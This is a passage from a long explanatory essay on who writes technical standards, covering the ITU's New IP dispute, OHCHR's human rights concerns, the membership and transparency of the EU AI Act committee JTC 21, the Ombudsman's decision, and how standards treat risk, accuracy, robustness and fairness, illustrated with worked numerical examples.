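ITU standards also matter in trade disputes. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, repeats critics' complaint that the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade in effect recognises only ISO, the IEC and the ITU as international standards bodies (*Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies*, 2023). An ITU version of the Internet Protocol might therefore have had a legal status that the IETF's version lacks.

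### What the UN human rights office found

OHCHR warned of recent proposals for permanent device identifiers on a shared ledger and for packet headers that reveal more to internet providers. These would allow "pervasive tracking" of users and make it easier to shut off particular devices. OHCHR did not name China or New IP, but it was almost certainly describing New IP.

It also criticized the protocols the IETF was defending. Several of them, including HTTP, which carries web pages, originally had no encryption. OHCHR holds that such weaknesses contributed to mass surveillance, a point few of New IP's opponents mentioned.

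The office rejected the idea that anyone can simply write human rights into a protocol, which answers part of Mueller's complaint. Its main concern was who takes part. Companies with the money to attend years of meetings dominate most standards bodies. A widespread belief that technology is neutral makes it hard for specialists in law, ethics or social science to be accepted as legitimate participants. At the ITU, a large company pays 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join the standardisation arm, and governments may object to particular organisations' membership. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, had seen "virtually no" experts on human rights or data protection at the ITU's meetings.

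OHCHR recommended that standards bodies publish their working documents and assess how each standard could affect human rights. In the facial recognition case, publication alone would have let outsiders object to the field for race in 2017 instead of waiting for a leak. An assessment is harder to make effective, because someone has to decide what happens after a bad result.

ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) opposed this approach. The American think tank feared that advocates and governments would "inject subjective issues into what is a technical process". It also singled out China for its ability to coordinate its firms and pressure other governments. These positions are in tension, because if rights have no place in a technical process, critics could validly object to New IP only on engineering grounds, not over surveillance.

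### Who benefits from "multistakeholder" standards

Western governments and internet organisations usually describe the alternative to the ITU as "multistakeholder" or "market-driven". Both terms imply that no state is in charge and that the best design gets adopted. RIPE NCC credited the internet's success to its "open, inclusive, multistakeholder approach", and the IETF expected market pressure to improve delivery times where users needed it.

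There is a good deal of truth in this. Anyone can read the IETF's drafts and join its mailing lists for free, whereas the facial recognition draft still requires a login. But participation in the IETF is uneven. According to 2021 IETF figures cited by OHCHR, 38.9% of meeting participants were in the United States, 9.7% in China (the next largest group), 7.2% in Germany and 4.8% in Britain. A process led by its participants favours American companies, and one led by the market favours firms that already have customers. A Western delegation that calls such a process neutral is also defending a system in which its own industry does well.

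China's 9.7% is also some evidence against the view that the country is trying to escape the IETF. Riccardo Nanni's 2021 article on mobile internet standards, based on interviews with experts, describes Chinese companies as increasingly comfortable in industry-led bodies, with commercial aims that do not always match the government's. New IP is one of the clearer cases of coordination, since a ministry and two state-owned carriers signed the proposal with Huawei. Even then, a Chinese education network's website published the IETF's rejection within about a week. ITIF is probably right that Beijing can align its firms when it wants to, particularly at the ITU, where governments have the final say, but this does not mean that every proposal from a Chinese engineer is the government's.

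Two years after the OHCHR report, some of the ITU's partners questioned the idea of purely technical standards. At an ITU event in July 2025, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, urged AI standards writers to move away from "a purely technical approach" and work with other disciplines. ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, agreed that AI governance was "not just about technology stuff" (Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025)).

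## Who writes the standards for the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to control its risks, use suitable training data and make the product accurate enough. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not specify how much bias or error is acceptable. The EU left such details to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and to JTC 21, the joint AI committee they set up in June 2021. Once the European Commission has approved JTC 21's standards, companies that follow them gain a legal advantage under the Act, which the ITU's standards do not provide.

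### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product legislation has set "essential requirements", for example that toys must be safe, while standards have supplied details such as how to test whether a toy catches fire. The European Commission described the procedure for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

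1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request. It sent the first one for AI in May 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and an amended one in 2025. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and groups such as consumers and workers.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
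3. CEN and CENELEC open each finished draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could repeat the tests. The Commission may hire consultants for this, but has decided to use its own staff for AI.
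6. If it is satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The last step creates the presumption of conformity, under which the law presumes that a high-risk AI system that follows the standard meets the Act's requirements. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the European Commission's *draft standardisation request for the ai act*. A standard on record-keeping, for instance, creates no presumption about accuracy.

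A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show some other way that its product complies. For most high-risk systems, the company assesses compliance itself, so the standard is often the only detailed description of compliance that anyone outside the company helped write. The tobacco case showed that a prescribed method can be very valuable to manufacturers.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials and scientists reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. A year later the Commission had not cited any standards for the AI Act in the Official Journal. It was worried about the delay and was considering issuing guidance to fill the gap.

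### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates business lobbying, tried to compile one in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as taking part, added a few from conference pages, and found 143 in total.

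| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, though it put the number of registered experts at more than 200. By February 2026 the Commission was giving the Ombudsman a different account. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, and said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

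Both figures may be accurate. If the committee had 200 experts, Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least 57 of them. The true share working for companies or consultancies was 39% if none of those 57 did, and 68% if all of them did. The group is too confident in seeing no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant gains little from it.

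The questionnaire also relied on self-reporting. The Commission did not give the number of replies or the exact percentages, and the results are on an internal platform closed to outsiders. Experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. But a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the group that ran the questionnaire, and a trade union has no obvious reason to overstate how well civil society is represented.

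The largest difference may come from the word "independents". Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with companies because companies may be paying them. A self-employed consultant might well tick "independent" on a questionnaire. If only seven of the 24 consultants had done so, and none of the 29 others counted as industry, a majority of the same 143 people would have been classed as outside industry.

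The consultants do not have to declare their clients, so even better sampling could not settle how to classify them. The committee's platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a general ban on disclosing identities and affiliations. The Commission's fuller quotation shows that the ban applies to information from outside the official minutes, and that participants can consent to disclosure. But at least one participant from a non-profit thought the rules forbade any discussion of who was on the committee.

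The LinkedIn count is more useful for identifying particular companies. It includes four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, and more than half worked for European firms, most of which had one representative each. The questionnaire could give a better picture of the whole committee if CEN and CENELEC published its results and the number of respondents.

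### Where the votes are

The national bodies vote, so even a majority of the experts would not control the result. Some national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Civil society had two of the 89 members in Britain and 4% of the members in France. These lists are stronger evidence of industry's weight than either count of JTC 21, though they too show only who is a member, not who does the work. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the subject and at most five wrote the standards.

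A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Barrett had warned that apparent agreement between countries might partly be agreement within one firm. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment made by another country's expert from the same company. Another participant, who asked to remain anonymous, recalled that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position agreed by their national body, but they could also influence the body's discussion of it.

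International committees add to the advantage. CEN and CENELEC reported in December 2023 that 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's came from IEC. SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, had a chair from Huawei's research arm. Civil society groups with a place in JTC 21 have no automatic right to join SC 42, and taking part in both would roughly double their costs.

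EU law gives four organisations, representing small companies, consumers, workers and the environment, a right to take part in JTC 21 but no vote. They still have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its standards work, and the workers' organisation, ETUC, receives €366,000. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi said that consolidating comments while attending the meetings was a full-time job.

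### Adding the word "technical"

In January 2025 the Commission wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produced, or for how they produced it. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with the case law. In its reply, the Commission complained that the quotation was incomplete, which was fair, because its original answer also explained that it could refuse to endorse a standard. But the Commission also misquoted itself, saying it had denied responsibility for the "technical content". It had added the word "technical" and left out the part about how the standards were produced.

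Under the revised position, the Commission must supervise the procedure and make sure that the standards match the law. If both are in order, it is "not empowered to interfere" in their technical content. This is a neutrality claim by a regulator, since it implies that whatever the law leaves open is an engineering question that private experts can settle without favouring anyone. The Commission benefits because it does not have to decide how much discrimination by a machine is tolerable and then defend the answer in public. CEN and CENELEC also benefit, because they keep control of documents that they sell.

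The claim of technical neutrality is sound for much of what a standards committee does. Engineers are better placed than officials to specify how to measure an error rate. But the Act also requires that the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions be "acceptable". If a test showed that hiring software wrongly rejects 8% of qualified women and 5% of qualified men, to take an invented example, someone would still have to judge whether a gap of three percentage points is acceptable. In the letter that opened the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman told the Commission that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

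The Commission's conduct also makes the line hard to draw. It had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as a way of meeting one of the Act's requirements, because ISO understood risk as risk to the organisation rather than to people. That was a good reason, and it concerned the substance of the standard. The Commission could act because it treated the definition of risk as a matter of legal compliance, and it could choose to treat a limit on bias the same way.

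The Commission cites the technical nature of standards to explain why it should stay out of the drafting, but the consumer organisation ANEC cites it to get the Commission to settle more before the drafting starts. In its position on reforming the system, ANEC insists that standardisation must remain "a technical tool that follows political decisions". It wants the Commission to write clearer requests and to keep final responsibility for whether standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights.

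### What industry brings

The Commission also argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". This argument is strong because companies are the main users of the standards and know where their systems fail, what records they keep and which tests they can run at a reasonable cost. A requirement that nobody knows how to test would leave a small company unsure how to comply and give an inspector nothing to check. Even Giorgi, who thinks private organisations should not decide questions of fundamental rights, sees some advantage in keeping technical details out of legislation.

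Industry does not have a single interest either. A European medical device maker that buys an AI model may want strict rules for the supplier, and a small firm may want a standard it can follow without hiring lawyers. The 55% figure counts both with Microsoft, which makes industry look more united than it probably is.

Still, an expert who knows what a requirement would cost usually works for an organization that would have to pay for it. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, said that many participants preferred standards describing best practice to "enforceable requirements". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, described how companies offer their internal policies as a starting point when the committee has no draft. This can save months, but the closer the standard stays to a company's policies, the less that company has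 to change.

The need for expertise explains why companies must take part, but not why the public can't know which ones do. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on policy and legislation. The Commission replied that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that the same rule would keep AI providers out of JTC 21. That is a good objection to copying the rule in full, but in making it the Commission also concedes that many of the experts have a stake in the result.

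Publishing delegates' employers would exclude nobody and would help other delegates decide how far to discount an endorsement. The Commission's reasons against this were weaker. In January 2025 it cited data protection and copyright, and in 2026 it added that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. JTC 21 has been more open than most committees. It has a public website, and in 2024 Hallensleben published an overview of its projects, a step he called highly unusual. But the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the committee's inclusiveness group produces, has to refer readers who want details to their national bodies, because all ongoing projects are confidential.

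### When a standard becomes law

Two judgments of the Court of Justice made it harder for the Commission to distance itself from the writing of harmonised standards. In October 2016, in the James Elliott Construction case, the Court pointed to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations' work and its duty to check the final drafts before publication. In March 2024, two organisations that campaign for public access to information, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, won access to several harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to disclose. The Court held that such standards "form part of EU law" because of their legal effects, and that the public therefore had an overriding interest in seeing them.

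If a cited standard is part of EU law, the people who drafted it have in effect written law, however technical the subject. The Commission accepted most of this. After the 2016 judgment, it revised its procedures for requesting and checking standards and began publishing references to them in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission recognised its "central role" before, during and after the drafting.

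The Commission refused to disclose the drafts. A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so in the Commission's view drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law. It therefore concluded that there "cannot be an overriding public interest" in disclosing them under the 2024 judgment, and that it had to refuse to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second goes further than the Court did. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the judges had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. People may have a strong interest in a document that isn't law, for instance because it shows who proposed a rule that will affect their chances of getting a job. On the Commission's reading, they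 have a right to free access to the standard only after it has been adopted and cited. They can comment during the public enquiry, but by then JTC 21's experts have usually settled most of the text.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September, inspected documents from the Commission and the standards organisations, and closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, was working to increase civil society's participation, and carried out a "meaningful substantive review" of standards before approval.

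The Commission therefore won the case because it supervised the work closely, not because it disclaimed responsibility for the content. The finding about substantive review also rests partly on what the Commission planned to do. It had reviewed the drafts in 2025 and told the Ombudsman how it would assess the finished standards, but as of its February reply it had not yet approved one for the AI Act.

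Anjinho judged only the Commission's conduct, so the decision does not establish whether JTC 21 is balanced or whose count of its members was right. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards organisations more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The public notice two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), leads with that request. The Commission is free to ignore such suggestions, but it is also asking Parliament to pass new transparency rules for the same organisations.

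### The proposed reform

The Commission had proposed a new regulation on standardisation on 6 October 2026, seven weeks before the decision. Executive vice-president Stéphane Séjourné introduced it by saying "Standards may be technical, but they are also strategic", and added that whoever sets them shapes future technologies and markets. In February the Commission had defended the existing system by calling standardisation private and "market driven". Séjourné was speaking about competition with other countries, but his argument applies equally to companies competing inside a committee.

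EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main changes. European and national standards organisations would face stronger duties to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and new requirements on transparency and accountability. Free public repositories would hold the standards developed under EU law, as the Court's rulings require. The repositories would not show who wrote the standards, so whether the public can find out depends largely on what the transparency rules require the organisations to publish.

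The Commission also wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim documents to help show that they comply, and make more use of specifications from outside the official European bodies. JTC 21's delays help explain the push for speed, but a campaign group with two experts needs time to read a draft, and an interim document could give companies some legal protection before the slower stages of consultation finish. ANEC has warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

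Opening the system to other organisations could also change who writes the rules. The Commission left ETSI out of its AI request, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. Under the proposal, outside specifications would be subject to conditions and safeguards, which will determine whether companies can take a text that JTC 21 resists to a more receptive body, as the supporters of traffic inspection did.

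Small companies support the aims of the reform. But SMEunited, which represents them in Brussels, objects in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce their role to helping with EU legislation, when they also need standards to compete. In December, SMEunited, Small Business Standards (SBS) and a builders' federation called for stronger representation, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

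If standards arrive late or fall short, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. The AI Act already allows this, and the proposal would clarify when the Commission may do so. Officials who answer to Parliament would then decide what counts as an acceptable risk. That would meet part of the objection to leaving such decisions to private experts, but officials can also work in private. *Common Specifications*, a paper by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, recommends using them only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency and participation in drafting. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposed regulation.

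## What the EU's AI standards decide and what they leave open

In December 2023, the month EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001. The standard describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how to assess risks, which records to keep and how to correct mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation complies. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) to have a quality management system, which covers many of the same subjects. The European Commission nevertheless ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, so JTC 21 had to write another standard.

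### Two meanings of "risk"

The case for adopting ISO/IEC 42001 was good. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, European standards work relies "preferably on international standards", and agreements with the international bodies allow Europe to adopt their texts in full. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) recommends reusing global clauses wherever possible, because companies that operate worldwide then face fewer conflicting rules and supporting tools reach the market sooner. Companies that had already paid for certification and the auditors who sell it would have gained most, but small firms would also prefer to keep one set of records instead of two.

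Bisconti and Galisai make an exception for obligations in European law that have no counterpart elsewhere. The European Commission thought it had found such an obligation, and in its reply to the Ombudsman it cited "foundational differences" in the two texts' concepts of risk and in the purposes of their management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and an organisation assesses it against its own objectives. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that risk under the AI Act combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The Act mainly addresses harms to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

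The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs among its high-risk uses. An invented example shows how the two definitions can lead to different decisions about such software. Suppose a company's hiring software handles 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men a year, and wrongly rejects 8% of the women and 5% of the men. Retraining it to close the gap would cost €200,000. The company's lawyers see a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost €1 million.

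| | Risk to the company's objectives | Risk of harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What may go wrong | The company loses a lawsuit | Qualified women lose interviews |
| Size | €50,000 on average (5% of €1 million) | 80 women wrongly rejected, against 50 men |
| Effect of buying insurance | Removes most of the risk | None |
| Effect of retraining | Costs four times the expected loss | Closes the gap |

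The AI Act requires the provider to reduce the risk to applicants as far as technically feasible and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that looked only at the first column would instead buy insurance and leave the software unchanged.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard, is less focused on the organisation's own interests than the table suggests. It also requires an organisation to assess the consequences of its AI for individuals and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. A conscientious company would therefore find the 30 additional women. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could know about these women, accept the risk and keep its certificate.

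The Commission's objection was therefore sound. The definition of risk lets a company assessing hiring software start from its own losses rather than the applicants', even though the wording appears to favour nobody and ISO uses much the same definition in its management standards for many subjects. Whose losses to start from is a value choice, and the EU had already made it in the Act.

### The first citation and the postponed deadlines

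The replacement is EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems under the AI Act. The national bodies' final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC announced its publication as the first standard in support of the Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Five days later, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

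A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to comply with Article 17. The standard applies in every sector and covers how the provider runs its business, not whether its products are accurate or fair. The company with the CV software could have every procedure in place and still have no agreed figure for the largest acceptable gap between women and men.

The Commission requested standards in ten areas: quality management, risk management, datasets, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026) reports that all the standards except the one for quality management were still in development. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025.

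Counts of JTC 21's output can overstate its progress. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, none of which create a presumption of conformity.

The missing standards helped to change the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, according to the ETUC newsletter on AI standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Their amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the rules for many high-risk systems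 were due to apply.

The amendment postponed the rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems such as CV software, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, had given the original transition periods as two or three years from August 2024.

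Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* justifies the postponement on the fair ground that companies should have the standards before they have to comply. But many of the experts writing the standards work for companies that gain from a later start. Nothing shows that these experts delayed the work on purpose. The Commission's original proposal would have given their employers more to gain from delay, because an unfinished standard could have held back the law. The dates are now fixed, so the obligations will apply whether or not JTC 21 has finished, unless legislators amend the Act again.

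The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It refers developers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of answers that are correct, so systems that make very different mistakes can be equally accurate. Suppose 1,000 people are tested for a disease that 100 of them have. System A misses 10 of the sick people and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones, while System B misses 90 and wrongly flags 10. Both make 100 mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. A system that flags nobody would also be 90% accurate, since its only mistakes would be the 100 sick people it misses.

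| | System A | System B | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people missed | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of sick people found | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 54% | 50% |

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the same problem in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* A skin cancer app advertised 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no" could score about as well. They analysed the Act, related standards and published research on melanoma detection, and identified four choices that anyone measuring accuracy has to make: which measures to use, how to weigh them against one another, which test data to use, and what level counts as good enough.

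Selecting a measure already involves a judgement about which mistakes matter. Ordinary accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that a miss is *U* times as bad as a false alarm. The total harm from each system is then

System A: 10*U* + 90  System B: 90*U* + 10.

The totals are equal when *U* is 1. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, A scores 190 and B scores 910, so A is much better. B is better when false alarms do more damage than misses, as they might if officials used the system to look for benefit fraud and stopped payments to everyone it flagged. Testing the software cannot determine *U*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even using such a number is controversial, because it assumes that someone can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

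A committee might try to avoid the issue by prescribing balanced accuracy, a common measure when a condition is rare. It averages the share of sick people the system finds and the share of healthy people it correctly clears. In this example, each missed person lowers the first share by one percentage point, while each false alarm lowers the second by a ninth of a point. Balanced accuracy therefore gives a miss nine times the weight of a false alarm because the test includes nine times as many healthy people as sick people, regardless of how much harm either mistake does.

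Choosing test data raises a similar difficulty. Melanoma looks different on different people, so a developer may want the test to represent both sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, with and without the disease, which makes 80 combinations. A test set of 1,000 images would average 12 or 13 for each, with far fewer for the rare ones. Developers often settle for matching each characteristic separately, which can hide poor results for a group such as older Black women.

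In its request to the standards organisations, the Commission says that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system does the job its developer designed it for, considering the risks to people, and should not be confused with the statistical measure. The planned European standard should explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to concentrate on procedure and leave the choices about values to providers, who must list and justify their metrics in the product's technical documentation. The standard was unfinished when they made this forecast, but its breadth makes the forecast plausible.

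### Robust against what, and fair by which measure

The Act's robustness requirement is just as incomplete without further choices. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two parts: which aspect of performance should remain stable, and which disturbances the system should withstand. A filter that selects videos for children should above all avoid selecting harmful ones, even if it misses many harmless ones. A shop's theft detector may reasonably make the opposite trade-off and accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves.

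To show how much the disturbances can vary, Tamponi and colleagues compared two published studies of software that looks for signs of disease in medical images. Both systems used the same general kind of neural network. In a study of kidney cancer, researchers tried to fool the software by making small changes to the images, using six methods at three strengths each. In a study of tuberculosis, researchers trained the software on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured how well the software separated sick from healthy patients before and after the disturbance.

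Each test suited its purpose, but passing one is little evidence of passing the other. A hospital that bought the kidney software because it was "robust" could still find that it worked poorly on patients from another country. Two studies chosen for their contrast cannot show how often this happens, but they are enough to show that a developer can learn very little from a bare requirement to be robust.

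The existing technical report on robustness, which Europe adopted from ISO and IEC, describes it as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No real system can do that, so the developer has to decide which circumstances the system must handle.

Choices about fairness can also conflict mathematically. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. The CV software invites 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group.

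| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people invited | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified people invited | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Share of invited people who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The software is fair by one common measure, because a qualified person's chance of an invitation is the same in either group, and an unqualified person's chance is too. But it is unfair by another measure, because an invitation is a less reliable sign of ability in the second group, and employers may begin to give it less weight. As long as the software makes mistakes and the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, nobody can adjust it to make all of these rates equal between the groups.

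Meding compared measures like these with European non-discrimination law. The Act does not define bias. Under non-discrimination law, a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group may still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. Judges decide this case by case, balancing one right against another, which a fixed formula cannot do. Meding also warns of "fairness hacking", in which a developer chooses whichever measure makes the software look fair. The reported figure can still be correct, as with the two methods for testing cigarettes.

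### Why committees stay general

Gornet (2025) attributes the vagueness of Europe's AI standards to standards organisations "playing it safe", keeping their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet's doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, draws on an analysis of 436 AI ethics charters and interviews with experts from JTC 21. The EU first wrote ethical principles, then turned them into law and asked for standards to put the law into practice. Gornet found that the standards tended to return to the language of the charters.

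The interviews suggest some reasons. The emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Experts from large companies could work in teams, while academics and civil society groups struggled to find time and money. The need for consensus probably contributes too, since a delegation has more reason to oppose a limit that its companies would not meet than a requirement for "appropriate" measures.

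Bisconti and Galisai offer a more innocent explanation for why the committee does not specify an error rate. A general standard has to cover medical devices, banks and school admissions, and no single rate suits all of them. A system that moderates online comments, for example, can miss far more cases than one that helps to diagnose disease.

Both explanations are probably right for different clauses. The need to cover every sector is a good reason to leave out a limit on missed diagnoses, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule that developers must report misses and false alarms separately, which would be useful in almost every sector. Gornet finished updating the thesis in March 2025, so it can't show how specific the final standards will be. But the Commission's review of the drafts that February also found problems with their level of detail.

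### The Commission's checklist

The Commission agreed its checklist for assessing standards with CEN and CENELEC, and used it for the February review. The checklist requires a standard to have unambiguous wording, repeatable tests and consistency with EU law. The standard must not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. Its own requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company.

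Each criterion is sensible, since courts should interpret the law and a company should be able to find out whether it has passed. The difficulty comes when the law uses a word such as "appropriate". Three possible clauses for the disease-detection system illustrate this.

A clause such as "The system shall achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" only repeats the Act and leaves the choice open. "The system shall miss no more than 15% of people with the disease" is clear and easy to test, but the committee has then decided what "appropriate" means. A third option is "The provider shall set a maximum share of missed cases, explain the choice and test the system against it." An auditor can check that the provider did all three things, and the committee doesn't have to choose a number. However, one provider could choose 15% and another 50%, and both would comply.

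The third clause also gives the provider a legal advantage. The Commission explains in its FAQ that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that a product does not comply. If the Commission cited such a clause, a regulator who thought 50% was far too high would have to prove it while knowing less about the system than the provider does. Leaving the number open therefore favours providers, even though the clause treats every provider alike.

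The second clause may be less improper than it looks. A toy standard that limits how fast a fabric may burn also gives a meaning to "safe", but people generally accept the limit as a technical detail, partly because there is long experience of testing how fabric burns and little disagreement that children should be protected from fire. AI has no comparable body of practice, so the line between specifying a requirement and interpreting the law is easier to dispute. Delegations can describe the same limit as engineering or as legal interpretation, depending on whether they support it.

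EN 18286 fits the last criterion awkwardly, because a quality management standard has to set requirements for the company. Article 17 does the same, so the Commission had good grounds for accepting the standard. Its subject may also help explain why it came first, since a committee can describe a good procedure for testing and record-keeping without agreeing on how many errors are acceptable.

### Common methods and separate limits

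Tamponi and colleagues, Gornet, and Bisconti and Galisai all want standards for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues propose adding these to the general standards, along with a public collection of tests that developers could help update. They note that the Commission, in its request, already allows requirements for specific sectors and asks for at least a range of technical options. The Joint Research Centre, by contrast, wanted a small number of general standards that were also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

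Bisconti and Galisai are more optimistic about what general standards can do. They would have the provider list the ways a system could cause harm, then link each one to a safeguard and each safeguard to a test. The general standard would define the tests and the evidence, while a separate document for each sector would set the limits. A document for hospitals might specify the minimum share of sick people a system must find, and one for railways could use the same kind of test with different limits.

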